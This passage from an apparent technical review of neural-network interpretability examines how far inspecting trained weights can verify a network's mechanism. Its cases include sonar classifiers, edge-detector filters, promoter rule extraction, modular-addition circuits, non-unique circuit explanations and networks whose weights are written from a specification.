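Every axis correlated with at least two hidden nodes. The best listeners identified echoes from targets at 90 degrees by their large transient, a short burst of energy, and so did the matching nodes. For the struck targets, both the listeners and two of the nodes used how fast the ringing died away. Other networks received the mix of frequencies instead of the sound over time, and their nodes measured how widely the frequencies spread, which is closely related to the rate of decay. Among the networks that received the sound over time, those trained with added noise came closest to the human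 strategy. Nodes trained on clean sounds did something related but more complicated.

This was closer to a real test than a comparison with listeners' descriptions, because an axis that matched no node would have counted against the networks. It was still lenient, because the two materials, two thicknesses and three angles make only 12 classes, so each correlation rests on 12 points. Two unrelated lists of 12 numbers have a correlation stronger than 0.58, positive or negative, about one time in 20. A search of 40 nodes would therefore find two such matches by chance, on average. The study of the weights in step 4 makes chance a less likely explanation, because a node that matched an axis by chance would not usually have weights that measure a transient.

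The listeners and networks could also agree because of the task. Both learned from the correct answers, and any listener or network that can tell 90-degree echoes from the rest must respond to some difference between them. The researchers also modelled only the best Navy listeners. A stronger comparison would have included listeners who performed poorly and checked that the networks resembled them less.

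Other sonar researchers examined weights for different purposes. Coughlin, Baran and Harrison (1992), in *Analysis of weights in a layered network for classifying active sonar returns*, trained a network on 33 echoes to decide whether a pulse had struck a target closer to end-on or to broadside. It was typically right more than 90 percent of the time on a larger set of echoes. They varied the number of hidden nodes and recorded what fraction of the weights changed during training. This fraction might help an engineer choose the size of a network, but it can't be compared with a sonar operator's knowledge. DeMetz and Brooks (1993) plotted the incoming weights during training on simulated target sounds and could relate the patterns in the weights to the sounds. Their work shows that features of the input are visible in the weights, but not that these are the features an expert would use.

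### Edge detectors as sums of standard filters

Image processing offers a much more exact standard, because its experts describe their tools in numbers. An edge detector looks at a small patch of a picture, multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a number from a grid called a template, and adds up the results. This is the Sobel template for horizontal edges:

$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&-2&-1\\0&0&0\\1&2&1\end{bmatrix}$$

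On a patch of uniform brightness, the positive and negative numbers cancel to give 0. If the three rows have brightness 2, 5 and 8, the result is −8 + 32 = 24.

Like an image filter, a hidden node with nine inputs from a 3×3 patch computes a weighted sum of them, before adding its bias and applying the sigmoid. Its incoming weights therefore form a template that an inspector can compare with known filters. Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2002), in *Analysis of Neural Networks in Terms of Domain Functions*, proposed making this kind of comparison in any field that has familiar building blocks, and suggested if-then rules for decision problems, basic control operators for controllers and differential operators for images. They were concerned with safety, since airlines, power stations and hospitals need to know how a system behaves in extreme circumstances, of which there are few examples.

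A differential operator measures how brightness changes from place to place. Let $x$ be the number of pixels to the right of the patch's centre and $y$ the number below it. If brightness varies smoothly, its value near the centre is approximately

$$f + x f_x + y f_y + \tfrac12x^2 f_{xx} + xy f_{xy} + \tfrac12y^2 f_{yy}$$

Here $f$ is the brightness at the centre, $f_x$ and $f_y$ are its slopes across and down the picture, and the last three terms describe how the slopes change. Multiplying this by the template's weights $w$ and adding over the nine pixels gives one coefficient for each term. The coefficient of $f$ is $\sum w$, that of $f_y$ is $\sum wy$, that of $f_{xx}$ is $\tfrac12\sum wx^2$, and so on. Van der Zwaag and colleagues use a longer derivation with a Fourier transform, but they get the same coefficients apart from a sign convention.

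The table applies the sums to three standard templates and to an invented "trained" node with the rows (−0.9, −2.1, −1.0), (0.1, 0, 0) and (1.0, 1.9, 1.1):

| Template | $f$ | $f_x$ | $f_y$ | $f_{xx}$ | $f_{xy}$ | $f_{yy}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, horizontal edges | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical line (each row −1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Spot (8 in the centre, −1 elsewhere) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
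| Invented trained node | 0.1 | −0.1 | 8.0 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 |

The invented node has irregular weights, but its coefficients show that it is a horizontal edge detector. Engineers call the first column zero-order, the two slopes first-order and the remaining three second-order. A large zero-order coefficient means the node averages brightness over the patch. The inspector finds diagonal edges by rotating the axes through every angle, recalculating the coefficients and looking for the angle at which each coefficient is largest.

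Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg (2003), in *On the Analysis of Neural Networks for Image Processing*, applied the method to a network with nine inputs, four hidden nodes and one output that they had trained on a picture with sharp edges. Three hidden nodes detected edges in different directions. The fourth was mainly a second-order filter, with a small first-order part. None of the four had a significant zero-order part, which is right for an edge detector because a uniformly bright patch contains no edge.

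The evidence lies in which coefficients are large, not in the fact that the filters could describe the nodes. Nine weights always convert into nine coefficients (the table omits three of higher order), so the method would also describe random weights. In a node with nine independent random weights, the zero-order coefficient would typically be slightly larger than either slope, with standard deviations in the ratio 3 to 2.4. The zero-order coefficient was insignificant in all four trained nodes, so training must have removed it.

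Van der Zwaag and colleagues trained a second network with the same layout on sharp, blurred and noisy edges. An image engineer would expect it to do some averaging, because averaging smooths out noise. Its zero-order parts were indeed larger than the first network's, and its second-order parts were somewhat stronger. This second case was closer to a test than the first, because a network without these parts would not have matched the engineer's expectation. However, the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the researchers judged the sizes from graphs without setting a threshold in advance.

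Van der Zwaag and colleagues also analysed larger networks, where the nodes were more varied. A few nodes had very strong higher-order coefficients and seemed to respond only to noise. Removing such a node often made the network worse at finding edges, even though its connections to the output were usually weak. They explain that a noise-detecting node lowers the network's confidence in an edge when the surrounding pixels are very noisy, which is where the edge-detecting nodes make mistakes.

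A small weight can do this because it changes the answer only in borderline cases. Suppose a network reports an edge when its output exceeds 0.5. In a grainy patch without an edge, the edge-detecting nodes might raise the output to 0.6. A noise node with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of −0.2 lowers it to 0.4, so the network no longer reports an edge. At a clean edge, the output might be 0.95 and the noise node's activation close to 0, so the network still reports the edge. Removal tests, like those on the fuel-tank alarm, would reveal the node's function only if the test pictures contained noise.

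The explanation is plausible, but van der Zwaag and colleagues give no counts and report no experiment that separates noisy patches from clean ones. They also do not complete the last stage of the analysis, a description of the whole network, though they say it should follow from the filters and their outgoing weights. The filters describe only the sums inside the nodes, so an inspector who knows that three nodes detect edges still cannot predict whether the network will detect a faint diagonal edge.

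Rajab, in *Application of Neural Networks Analysis in Image Feature Extraction*, later used the method on networks with 4 to 20 hidden nodes and noted that the original work had not specified the amount of noise. As a check, Rajab ran seven templates over a photograph. The two with strong zero-order parts smoothed the image, while the other five brought out edges. This confirms that the coefficients describe what the templates do to a real picture, but it cannot show how much the network's output depends on each template. Van der Zwaag's 2003 thesis, *Using Domain-Specific Basic Functions for the Analysis of Supervised Artificial Neural Networks*, extends the approach to a network that classifies images of characters, with prototypes as the building blocks, one typical image for each class.

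### Biologists' rules for DNA promoters

In the DNA case study, researchers built expert knowledge into the network before training. DNA is a chain of four kinds of bases, written A, C, G and T. A promoter is a short stretch of DNA where the enzyme RNA polymerase attaches to start the expression of a gene. Biologists had found that promoters tend to have particular bases in two regions, about 35 and 10 places before the gene starts. Some also believed that the bases outside these regions matter because they affect the DNA's twist, or conformation, and so help line up the two attachment sites.

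Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, wrote these beliefs as rules. The rules classified a sequence as a promoter if it had a correct minus-35 region, a correct minus-10 region and a correct conformation, with four alternative patterns for each. They tested the rules on 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long. The rules recognised none of the promoters, so they were right only about the other 53 sequences.

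The rules failed because they required a perfect match. Even the most reliable bases in the minus-10 region each appear in only about 85 percent of promoters. If three such bases occur independently, about 61 percent of promoters contain all three. A rule that also requires other bases in three separate places will hardly ever apply.

Towell and Shavlik turned the rules into a network in which each rule was a node with strong connections from its conditions. For example, a node for "A if B and C" could have weights of 4 from B and C and a bias of −6. With both conditions true, its total is 2 and its sigmoid output is about 0.88. With only one true, the total is −2 and the output is about 0.12. They added weak connections from other inputs so that training could use bases that the biologists had overlooked. The network had 228 inputs, one for each of the four possible bases at each of the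 57 positions.

After training, the network had about 3,000 connections. To turn it back into rules, Towell and Shavlik treated each node as a switch that is either on or off and followed these steps:

1. Group the node's incoming weights by size, and replace each weight with the average of its group.
2. Delete any group that cannot affect whether the node is on, or that never does so for a training example.
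3. Retrain the biases, with the remaining weights fixed, to correct for these changes.
4. Write the result as a rule, in the form "at least M of these N conditions" where possible.

In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a node has four weights of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. Suppose it needs a total above 11 to switch on. Two large weights are enough because they add up to 12.2. One large weight and all four small ones reach only 10.5, so the small weights never matter, and the rule is "at least 2 of these 3". An older method, which listed every combination of inputs that could switch a node on, produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter network. The new method produced nine rules when Towell and Shavlik trained on all the examples.

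They could then compare the new rules with the biologists'. One minus-35 pattern did not change, but most of the others now accepted imperfect matches. For example, one original minus-10 rule required T, A, A and T in the second, third, fifth and seventh places of the region. In the revised rule, each of these bases adds 3.8 points, and a sequence needs more than 10 points to pass. Three correct bases are enough, with 11.4 points, unless the second base is A, which subtracts 3 points and leaves the sequence at 8.4. A G in second place adds 3 points, almost as much as the T that the biologists required.

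A molecular biologist can dispute a rule that specific, which is the main advantage of this case over the sonar studies. The network also recognised new sequences far better than the original rules did. On sequences held back from training, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network (the difference was not statistically significant) and significantly more accurate than the rules from four other methods.

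But some of the agreement with the biologists was built in, because the network started out as their rules. A rule may have survived only because the training data did not require a change. Departures from the rules are better evidence, because the data had to move the weights from their initial values. Towell and Shavlik also named nodes by their meanings before training, such as "minus-10", which assumes that training preserved those meanings. They found that meanings usually stayed stable, but warned that a node's meaning can shift a long way when the original rules lack a concept that the network needs. *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) had dealt with part of this problem by extracting separate rules for features that the network constructed itself.

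The most important result for a safety inspector concerns the network's mistakes. Towell and Shavlik checked how often the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on the training examples:

| Task | Overall agreement | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(Splice junctions, their second task, are the points where a cell cuts out surplus sequence while making a protein. The promoter figures do not quite fit together, since an average of 98 and 10 cannot be 99, but the contrast is far too large for this to matter.)

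The promoter task has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with the network when it is wrong are right. The rules therefore described the network well only where its answers were correct. Someone who read and approved all nine rules would have learned almost nothing about the network's errors, even though the rules agreed with the network 99 percent of the time overall.

Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that the network had fitted accidents in its training data, and that extracting the rules removed much of this. In tests on artificial problems, they traced the network's errors on new examples to chance correlations among its many small weights. Extraction deletes small weights to make the rules readable, which also removes these faults. In their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, the extracted promoter rules had a lower error rate than the networks,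 but this advantage disappeared once they changed the training to reduce overfitting.

Any two accurate systems agree most of the time, so high overall agreement is easy to reach when the network is usually right. An inspector should therefore measure agreement separately on the cases the network gets wrong.

### When a network departs from expert belief

The promoter network dropped the conformation rules completely. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the bases outside the two main regions matter less than biologists had suggested. One of the other learning methods also dropped these rules and another seldom used them, which supports Towell and Shavlik's interpretation.

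This support is weaker than it appears because all the methods learned from the same small set of sequences. The 53 non-promoter sequences all came from one fragment of viral DNA, which researchers believed contained no promoters because RNA polymerase did not bind to it. The original conformation rules also required exact matches to long, scattered patterns, so they would rarely have applied even if conformation matters a great deal. The network may therefore have dropped these rules because they described conformation poorly.

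An inspector who fails every network that departs from expert knowledge will reject networks that have learned something true. The promoter network would have failed on most of its rules, although the rules it replaced could not find one promoter. But if the inspector accepts every departure as a discovery, no network can fail. Towell and Shavlik treated the bases that the network kept as confirmation of the biologists' rules, and treated the conformation rules that it dropped as evidence against a hypothesis. Each reading is reasonable, but if both are allowed, no result would have counted against the network.

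Hidden nodes often differ from expert knowledge in this way. The noise-detecting nodes match none of the usual edge filters, but they improved the edge detector. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser found hidden nodes that corresponded to vowels and consonants, and others that responded to "novel and nonstandard features". A phonetician could not tell from the weights alone whether an unfamiliar feature was a real property of speech or an accident of the recordings.

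Forcing a network to follow the experts instead can be worse than giving it no expert knowledge, even when the experts are only slightly wrong. Towell and Shavlik showed this with an artificial problem whose correct rule they knew. They built networks from 15 deliberately faulty versions of the rule, and in seven cases the network could not learn even its training examples. Replacing a single necessary condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. Ordinary networks with random starting weights learned the same problem reliably from 47 percent of the possible examples.

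When a hidden node differs from expert knowledge, researchers can test whether the difference reflects something real by using evidence that did not come from the network or its training data. A biologist could change the bases outside the two main regions and measure whether RNA polymerase still attaches. An image engineer could remove a node thought to detect noise and compare the results on noisy and clean pictures. If the explanation is right, only the results on noisy pictures should get worse. Agreement with experts needs the same kind of test when they also supplied the training labels, since the network could have learned their mistakes.

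It also helps to write down the expected features before inspecting the network, and to report every node that matches none of them. The Office of Naval Research project came nearest to this, because it had measured the listeners' axes separately from the networks, but the researchers started from the axes and looked for matching nodes. Starting from the nodes and counting those that matched no axis would have been more useful for safety, since an unexplained node could be computing an unintended function.

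Some engineers may prefer to keep what the network learned and discard the network. Van der Zwaag and colleagues suggest using a trained network as a "construction advisor" that shows an engineer how to build a conventional system from familiar parts. Towell and Shavlik's nine rules could serve the same purpose. They were about as accurate as the network on new sequences, and a reviewer could trace and test each one as ordinary software. It would no longer matter that the rules agreed poorly with the network on the cases it got wrong, because the rules would replace the network.

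## Experiments on networks whose correct mechanism is known

Nobody could verify Gorman and Sejnowski's explanation of how their sonar networks told a cylinder from a rock, because nobody had another way to find out. People who inspect real systems nearly always have this problem. To measure how reliable inspection is, researchers need networks whose workings they can establish independently. Some have chosen tasks simple enough to write as a formula. Others have used networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation, or have written the weights directly instead of training them.

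### Reading arithmetic from a single layer

Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova (2019), in *Numerical Discrimination of the Generalisation Model from Learnt Weights in Neural Networks*, tried to recover simple arithmetic from trained weights, with safety-critical systems in mind. Their network had a single layer and no activation function, so each node output the weighted sum of its inputs. Such a layer can only produce a straight line if the input $x$ is a single number, so they changed how they fed numbers into the network.

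They represented the range from 0 to 10 as a row of 100 inputs, each standing for one point on a number line. A value turns on the two points nearest to it, in proportion to how close it is to each, and leaves the other 98 at zero. The value 5 lies halfway between two points, so both receive 0.5. If $x$ lies a fraction $t$ of the way from point $p$ to the next, the output is

$$y=(1-t)\,w_p+t\,w_{p+1}+b$$

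The layer is a lookup table that interpolates linearly between its entries, so when $x$ falls exactly on a point, the output is that point's weight plus the bias. A network that has learned $y=x\sin x$ must therefore have weights that trace the curve $x\sin x$, shifted by the bias. The plot of the trained weights showed this curve, with a bias of about −0.24.

Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova then added a second row of 100 inputs for $z=x/2$ and trained the network to output $z\sin x$. The weights for $z$ traced a curve similar to the one for $x$ but half as wide. The weights for a third row, $v=z+4$, traced the same curve as those for $z$, shifted four units to the right. The researchers could therefore read the scaling from the curve's width and the addition from its shift.

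Both relationships exist in the training data, where $z$ was exactly half of $x$ in every example, so the two rows had to line up. The network adds a contribution from $x$ to a contribution from $z$. It does not halve anything, and it cannot multiply $z$ by $\sin x$. Raising $z$ from 1 to 2 therefore changes its output by the same amount whatever $x$ is, whereas in the true formula the change would be $\sin x$. An inspector who inferred the network's operations from the plot would be wrong as soon as $x$ and $z$ varied independently.

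The heights of the curves are misleading too. The curves for $z$ and $v$ were about one and a half times as tall as the one for $x$. Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova attribute this to the narrower range of values, since each weight in that range received more updates. Because $z$ never exceeded 5, training left the weights for higher values untouched. When they tried varied starting weights, traces of those weights remained in the unused ranges. A safety engineer can use these traces to identify inputs about which the network has learned nothing. They suggest choosing the starting weights so that such inputs lead to a safe outcome.

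They acknowledge that the method relies on the input format, but argue that images have a similar format. The resemblance is weak, because a photograph has thousands of active pixels at once, and a pixel's position is not a quantity on a number line, so the weights would not trace a recognisable curve. With a hidden layer of ReLU nodes, a single weight would also no longer correspond simply to a single output value.

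### Two ways to add numbers on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to do modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit, just as three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The limit here was 113. The network was a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 512 hidden ReLU nodes. A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the lists through a mechanism called attention. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

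Everybody knows the right answers to this task, but that does not reveal how a network computes them. Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the weights. For inputs $a$ and $b$, and with $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, the network does the following:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as points on a circle, at angles $wa$ and $wb$.
2. It multiplies and adds their sines and cosines to get the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$.
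3. It gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

A single circle gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the correct one. With $k=14$, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the one that is wrong by 8 would score only about 1.4.

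The first clue was that the embeddings repeated at regular intervals. Nanda and colleagues then fitted a formula based on a single circle to each hidden node, and for 433 of the 512 nodes it explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activation. To test the explanation, they replaced parts of the network with the formulas that supposedly described them. The table gives the resulting loss, a measure of error:

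| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 nodes with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the outputs with a weighted sum of the five cosine scores | 0.00000005 |
| Remove from the hidden activations everything that matches the five circles | 5.27 |

The last figure is worse than random guessing. This result is much stronger evidence than a label that fits some activations, because the formulas had to produce the answers in the network's place. However, 79 nodes still lack a good description. The cosine scores also have a lower loss than the network, so they leave out whatever makes the network slightly worse. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules had the same problem and left out nearly all of their network's mistakes. The omission matters less here because the network answered almost every pair correctly.

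Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to study training. The network memorised its training examples early on but answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By measuring how well the five circles worked on their own, they found that the mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400, although the outputs did not show it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats this sudden late learning as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

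*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that this is only one of the ways networks do modular addition. Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with a limit of 59, comparing a normal transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary feed-forward ReLU network. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The normal transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which the paper calls the Clock, while the other used a different method, called the Pizza.

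The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies towards 8 o'clock, at the other end of the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, like a pair of opposite pizza slices. To find the line, the network needs only absolute values, which ReLU nodes can compute easily, as they did in the fuel-tank network B. The Clock method needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

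The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. This weakness appears in the formulas for the two methods' scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues used it to design tests that tell the methods apart:

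| Test | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in $a$ and in $b$ | 99% | 33% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score that remains among pairs with the same $a-b$, as a share of all variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when the network keeps only its three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

The Pizza method treats $a$ and $b$ symmetrically, so the first figure should be high. Its scores depend on $a-b$, so the second should be low. Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75 percent. An inspector who considered only the Clock might have accepted 75 percent as a reasonable fit, especially after seeing the circles.

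Small design changes determined which method a network learned. As Zhong and colleagues raised the strength of attention from constant to normal, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Many learned neither. Of the one-layer transformers that answered all the held-out examples correctly, 34 percent had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was between 6 and 12 percent among those with two to four layers. The best-understood mechanism in this field therefore describes a minority of the networks that solve the task. Networks without circular embeddings arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

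*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a more general procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of nodes narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only the correct answer belongs to every set. In one Pizza network, a group with $k=15$ could not distinguish well between answers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.93. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) still separates the two methods when it reviews earlier work, because the Clock multiplies embeddings and the Pizza only adds them.

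Both descriptions can be true, since they differ in their level of detail. The more detailed one is more useful to a safety engineer here because it predicts that a Pizza network has its smallest margins when the inputs are nearly opposite. The engineer therefore knows which pairs to test first if the network will run on less precise hardware.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Zhong and colleagues found different mechanisms in different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a given network has only one correct explanation. They trained networks with two inputs and two hidden layers to compute logic gates such as AND, OR and XOR. The networks were small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations and keep every one that passed the usual tests.

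Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as having two parts, a logical procedure and the places in the network that carry it out. Researchers usually search for explanations in one of two directions, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

In the circuit-first approach, the researchers looked for a circuit, a subset of nodes and connections that still gives every correct answer with everything else removed. They then labeled each node in the circuit with a logic gate. A label passes if some cut-off separates the node's activations into "on" and "off" as that gate requires, given the labels of the nodes that feed into it.

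In the algorithm-first approach, they began with a logical formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for nodes that could play the part of each step. They tested a match by interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input and record the activation of a node.
2. Run it on a second input, but force the node to take the recorded activation.
3. Make the same swap in the formula.
4. Check that the network and the formula give the same answer.

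A match is perfect if the network and the formula give the same answer for every pair of inputs. For example, suppose the nodes of fuel-tank network A mean "at least one sensor is high" and "both sensors are high". If we record $A_2=1$ from the input (1,1) and force that value while running (0,1), the network outputs 1 − 2 = −1, so the alarm stays silent. Both steps of the formula are now true, so it also predicts silence.

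One of Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks had three nodes in each hidden layer and 25 weights and biases in total. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from formulas and searched the network for matches. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they described different procedures or put the same procedure in different places.

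The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Increasing each hidden layer from two nodes to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first approach, even though the larger network has just 51 weights and biases. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one algorithm-first match. The circuit-first counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70 percent of the network.

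Changes to training helped only partly. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decrease stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of explanations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of matching formulas. Even networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

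Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had three nodes each. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209.

### What the competing explanations disagree about

The weights of a network with 51 numbers determine exactly one function, so these alarming counts do not mean that it computes 910,000 different things. The ambiguity arises when an inspector replaces the numbers with "on" and "off" and leaves out part of the network.

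Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit in another XOR network. In 12 of them, the first node means "not both inputs are on" and the second means "neither input is on". In the other 12, the two meanings are swapped. The activations are the same in both cases, and only the cut-offs differ. An inspector who wrote down the weighted sums would not have to choose a cut-off. Two nodes in the same network could each serve as "A or B", so every matching formula had at least two possible locations, which is the redundancy that removal tests find.

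So the result is much stronger evidence against labels than against formulas such as $y_B=|x_1-x_2|$, which describe the whole network exactly. Unfortunately, inspectors usually produce labels, because exact formulas soon become too long to read.

The fuel-tank alarm also shows that an explanation can pass the interchange test and still hide an error. The labels for network A pass all 32 possible swaps on the four test patterns, 16 for each node, yet these same labels hid the false alarm in a half-full tank. A perfect score means only that an explanation holds for the tested inputs, and Méloux and colleagues' inputs were all at or near 0 and 1.

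Choosing the simplest explanation does not always identify the correct one. Méloux and colleagues argue that several equally simple explanations often remain, and that it would be odd to reject one because it contains one node more than another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same research unit in Grenoble, gives an example in which the simplest explanations are wrong. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only $A$ or only $B$ gives the right outputs. These are the two simplest explanations, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

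A better test is to set $X$ to 0 and force $A$ to 1. The network outputs 1, whereas an explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0. Forcing $B$ rules out the explanation that includes only $A$, which leaves only the one with both nodes. Adding tests can remove explanations but never add any, which is an argument for forcing activations as well as removing nodes. Finding the tests that separate the candidates is unsolved in large networks. In a small network, forcing activations takes little more work than removing nodes.

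*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It recommends repeating any inspection on copies of the network with random weights. If the method finds equally good explanations in those copies, its result for the trained network means little. If the trained network beats all of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, about 0.048. When the researchers looked for information about sentiment inside a language model, every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in randomised copies. None of the sonar or image-processing studies reported this kind of check.

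Others accept that explanations are not unique but question whether this matters. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that an explanation only needs to be useful for predicting and controlling a network. Such an explanation would be enough for many engineering purposes, provided that competing explanations make the same predictions. Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that structurally different circuits carried out the same function in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studied what happens when a developer files an explanation as evidence, found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable.

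The number of alternatives may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If small networks behave similarly, explanations would be least settled in borderline cases, where a safety engineer needs them most. Using a larger network will not by itself solve the problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, and explains that the number of such circuits multiplies as networks grow.

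### Training networks to have few connections

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero, so that each node had only a few connections. They then removed as much of each model as they could without spoiling its performance on a simple task.

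One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to describe in full. One node detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and attention copied that information to the end of the text. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

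For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made it easier to read but less capable. Larger models offered a better compromise, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. That would be impractical for a large language model, but a network with 50 hidden nodes needs so little computation to train that the loss of accuracy might matter more.

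A network with few connections can also have more than one explanation. Gao and colleagues searched for a small circuit sufficient for each task. In the example with nodes $A$ and $B$, that kind of search would keep one node and discard the other.

### Writing the weights from a specification

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to design it. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a plain-language description of a task and a fixed layout of nodes for a small network. The language model then wrote a short program that set every weight without using training data. The tasks included finding the day of the week for a date, checking the digits of a card number and finding the shortest route through a road network.

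For each network, the researchers tried to produce a certificate, a proof that it gives exactly the right answer for every input in a stated range. Running the network on every input is a proof if the computer does no rounding. Rounding is a problem because it can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that no rounding occurs if the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions and the sums stay below about 16.8 million units.

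When there were too many inputs to run, they used the structure of the network. There are $10^{16}$ possible 16-digit card numbers, but as the digits go in one by one, the sums inside the network can reach only 145 different states, which a computer can check in a tenth of a second.

They certified 12 of the 15 networks as exact. One of the 12 needed a correction first, because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day. For a tougher test, they generated 30 new specifications with random details. They certified 25 of the language model's first attempts as exact, and five others, all tax calculators, stayed within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar tested. A smaller open model passed 23 of the 30, and 25 when it had more time and could run its code.

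A certificate also includes the limit beyond which a network is no longer exact. The route-finding network gives the starting point a value of 4,096 and subtracts the length of each road along the way, but its values cannot go below zero. It is therefore correct up to a distance of 4,096 and outputs 4,096 for any greater distance. On a chain of roads of length 5, Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that the first error would come at the 820th road, where the distance reaches 4,100, and it did. The network had passed every earlier test on maps with up to 200 junctions, where no distance could exceed 995.

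Ordinary tests also missed smaller faults. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights in their networks and found 567 changes that made a network inexact. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of them, or 7.4 percent.

These networks restore much of the traceability that training destroys, so a reviewer can find out why a weight has its value. In six of the ten networks that direct internet traffic, for example, the output weights are powers of two that give priority to the most specific matching route, as the specification requires. However, the certificate is only as reliable as the specification, and outside its stated range a network can give wrong answers without warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that an ordinary program is simpler for a rule that stands alone. Their method makes more sense where the hardware can run only networks, or where a system combines written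 parts with trained ones.

It cannot replace training when nobody can write the specification, as with sonar echoes, but it helps explain what an inspector will find in trained weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, under common training methods, the weights from an input that is never active in training do not depend on the training data. Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova saw a case of this in their unused number ranges. A network trained on dates from 1900 to 2099 was right for only 7 to 15 percent of dates in other centuries, no better than guessing the day of the week at random.

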